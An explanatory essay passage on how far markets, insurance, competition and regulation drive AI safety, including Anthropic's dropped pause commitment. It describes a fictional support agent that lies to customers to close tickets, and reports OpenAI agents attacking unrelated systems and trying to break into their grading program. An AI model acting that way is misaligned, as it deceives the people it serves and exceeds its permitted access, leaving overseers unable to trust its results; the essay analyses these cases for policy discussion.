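Insurance could show firms the cost of an AI tool's mistakes before they buy it. In 2025 several insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, designed by a start-up called Armilla, for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. A claim might be covered if a chatbot's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%, but not if it had always been 85%. Other insurers have moved the opposite way. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers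 exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm with that exclusion has to pay for its model's mistakes itself, which ought to make it choose more carefully if it knows about the exclusion.

Liability works when the victim knows what happened and can prove a loss, and the company is able to pay. In the support department's cost formula, it raises the cost of each mistake that reviewers miss. It does little about the forged invoice, because the victim may never learn which model wrote it, and nothing about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

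### Can an unreliable model be sold?

Some people think the profit motive will push developers to do far more than prevent wrong answers and leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) makes this case for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, was writing for readers who cared about winning and not much about safety. He argues that developers supervise today's models by having people judge the results, which stops working once a model writes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow. Developers then can't detect bad behaviour, so they can't prevent it. No company could deploy such a model widely without some assurance that it wouldn't break the law, so a developer that solved alignment could sell its model when its rivals couldn't. Even if there were only a 50% chance that the problem would block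 deployment, solving it would be worth a great deal of money.

The argument is convincing for faults that buyers can recognise. Firms hesitate to let an agent talk to customers unsupervised because of what it might say, and a developer that removes that worry wins the contract. But much of the pressure Aschenbrenner describes comes from newspapers, employees, boards and governments rather than from buyers. Aschenbrenner expected these groups to react to powerful AI as abruptly as they had to covid. One reply in the online discussion of the post made the same point about buyers, and added that the market gives companies no reason to solve the more speculative safety problems and that good regulation of deployment is hard to write. Almost three years after the post, Anthropic reported that safety had yet to gain real traction with the American federal government.

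People who expect profit to produce safety often cite computer security, where expensive breaches created an industry to prevent them. Breaches became expensive partly because laws oblige companies to tell people when they have lost their data. Without those laws, a firm could often have hidden a breach. Another problem, which Aschenbrenner raises in a footnote, is that a valuable alignment method might become a trade secret. The developer that found it would then have safer models, while its rivals kept selling dangerous ones.

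The telecom company in the quiet scenario judges its support agent by the tickets it closes, so it can get exactly what it pays for and still be badly served. Suppose 100 customers a day report a dead line, and 40 of them need a visit from an engineer, which takes three days to arrange. An honest agent can close 60 tickets that day. An agent that falsely tells the other 40 customers that an engineer has already been and found no fault can close all 100, though those 40 still have no telephone. The manager sees the closure rate rise from 60% to 100%, and calls to the help desk fall because people have been told there is nothing to fix.

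The agent can lie without any wish to deceive, because training made it more likely to do whatever closed tickets. A false sentence costs a fraction of a cent, while a visit costs perhaps $100. In the story, the company finds out when customers complain on social media. It would then gladly pay for a fix, such as counting a ticket as closed only when the customer confirms that the line works. That would stop this lie, because customers can tell whether a telephone works, but it wouldn't stop an agent from falsely telling people that they aren't entitled to compensation, since most would believe it.

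The story is fiction, but Taobao's assistant raised customers' ratings without reducing the share who came back with the same problem. Some real agents have gone much further to get a score. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. The actual damage was small, so few buyers had a financial reason to change supplier.

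### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

If buyers won't pay for some kinds of safety, a developer that cares about them has to cover the expense itself while competing with developers that don't. Anthropic tried to bind itself in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set thresholds for what its models could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each threshold required. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, three days before the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that doesn't include that commitment.

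Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this hadn't yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could reach the highest level of security alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Futurism that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

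Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says it corrected a bad design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky says the aim should be "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. To protect the models from government-backed thieves by then, the company would have had to pause, potentially for years, and Karnofsky didn't think that would help while others kept going. The old rules also distorted the company's judgement, because staff who found that a model had crossed a threshold might have had to stop work on it.

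The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards. It moves the stricter ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and adds public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. A later revision states that Anthropic remains free to pause if it sees fit.

Critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable but objected to Anthropic having made it. Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that the previous version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold first without equivalent protection, whereas the new one lets Anthropic cross first. Mowshowitz also quotes Ruben Bloom, who had predicted years earlier that competition would wear away any such commitment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at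 the AI Now Institute, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thinks Anthropic has always given too little attention to everyday harms such as chatbot errors.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were critical at first but became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and note that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, liked the risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which each small step is easy to justify.

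Karnofsky may be right about the design, and Habryka is right that people relied on the promise, but they hardly differ on the effect of competition. The supplier with the strongest stated commitment to safety decided that it couldn't promise to stop selling or training while its rivals continued, even though its annual revenue had already reached billions of dollars.

Nine months later it did slow down a little. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. The month before, the company's share filing had suggested that it wouldn't slow frontier development on its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently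 didn't see the delay as a disaster, but they might also have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A company that has just raised $81 billion can also afford a short delay more easily than most.

### Where the rest comes from

Buyers will pay for accuracy, for privacy and for a model that doesn't embarrass them, which are much of what a support or accounts department needs. A market without any safety-motivated developers would probably have supplied these, though perhaps after a few more scandals. But most buyers have little reason to pay for one safeguard Karnofsky describes, the filters (called classifiers) that Anthropic runs to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block innocent requests, which annoys customers, some of whom ask for exemptions. A firm that uses a model to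 match invoices gains nothing from them and would be slightly better off with a supplier that didn't have them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models this hard to misuse without something very like its scaling policy.

Some of the remaining safety comes from competition for staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in the theory, but there is some evidence for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of the first one, and eleven companies have now done so. But copying a document is easy, and Anthropic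 dropped the most demanding part of its own framework, the promise to pause.

Legislation can make every competitor bear the same cost, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards, and that without regulation, a few companies racing for market share will produce the worst outcomes. California, New York and the European Union now require the leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is much weaker than requiring them to meet a standard. Lawmakers borrowed from the companies' voluntary frameworks, so safety-motivated developers had some influence on these laws.

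Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei now wants the law to go further. He wants it to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and to block developers from training or deploying models whose abilities exceed their safeguards. He also proposes that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own in the meantime.
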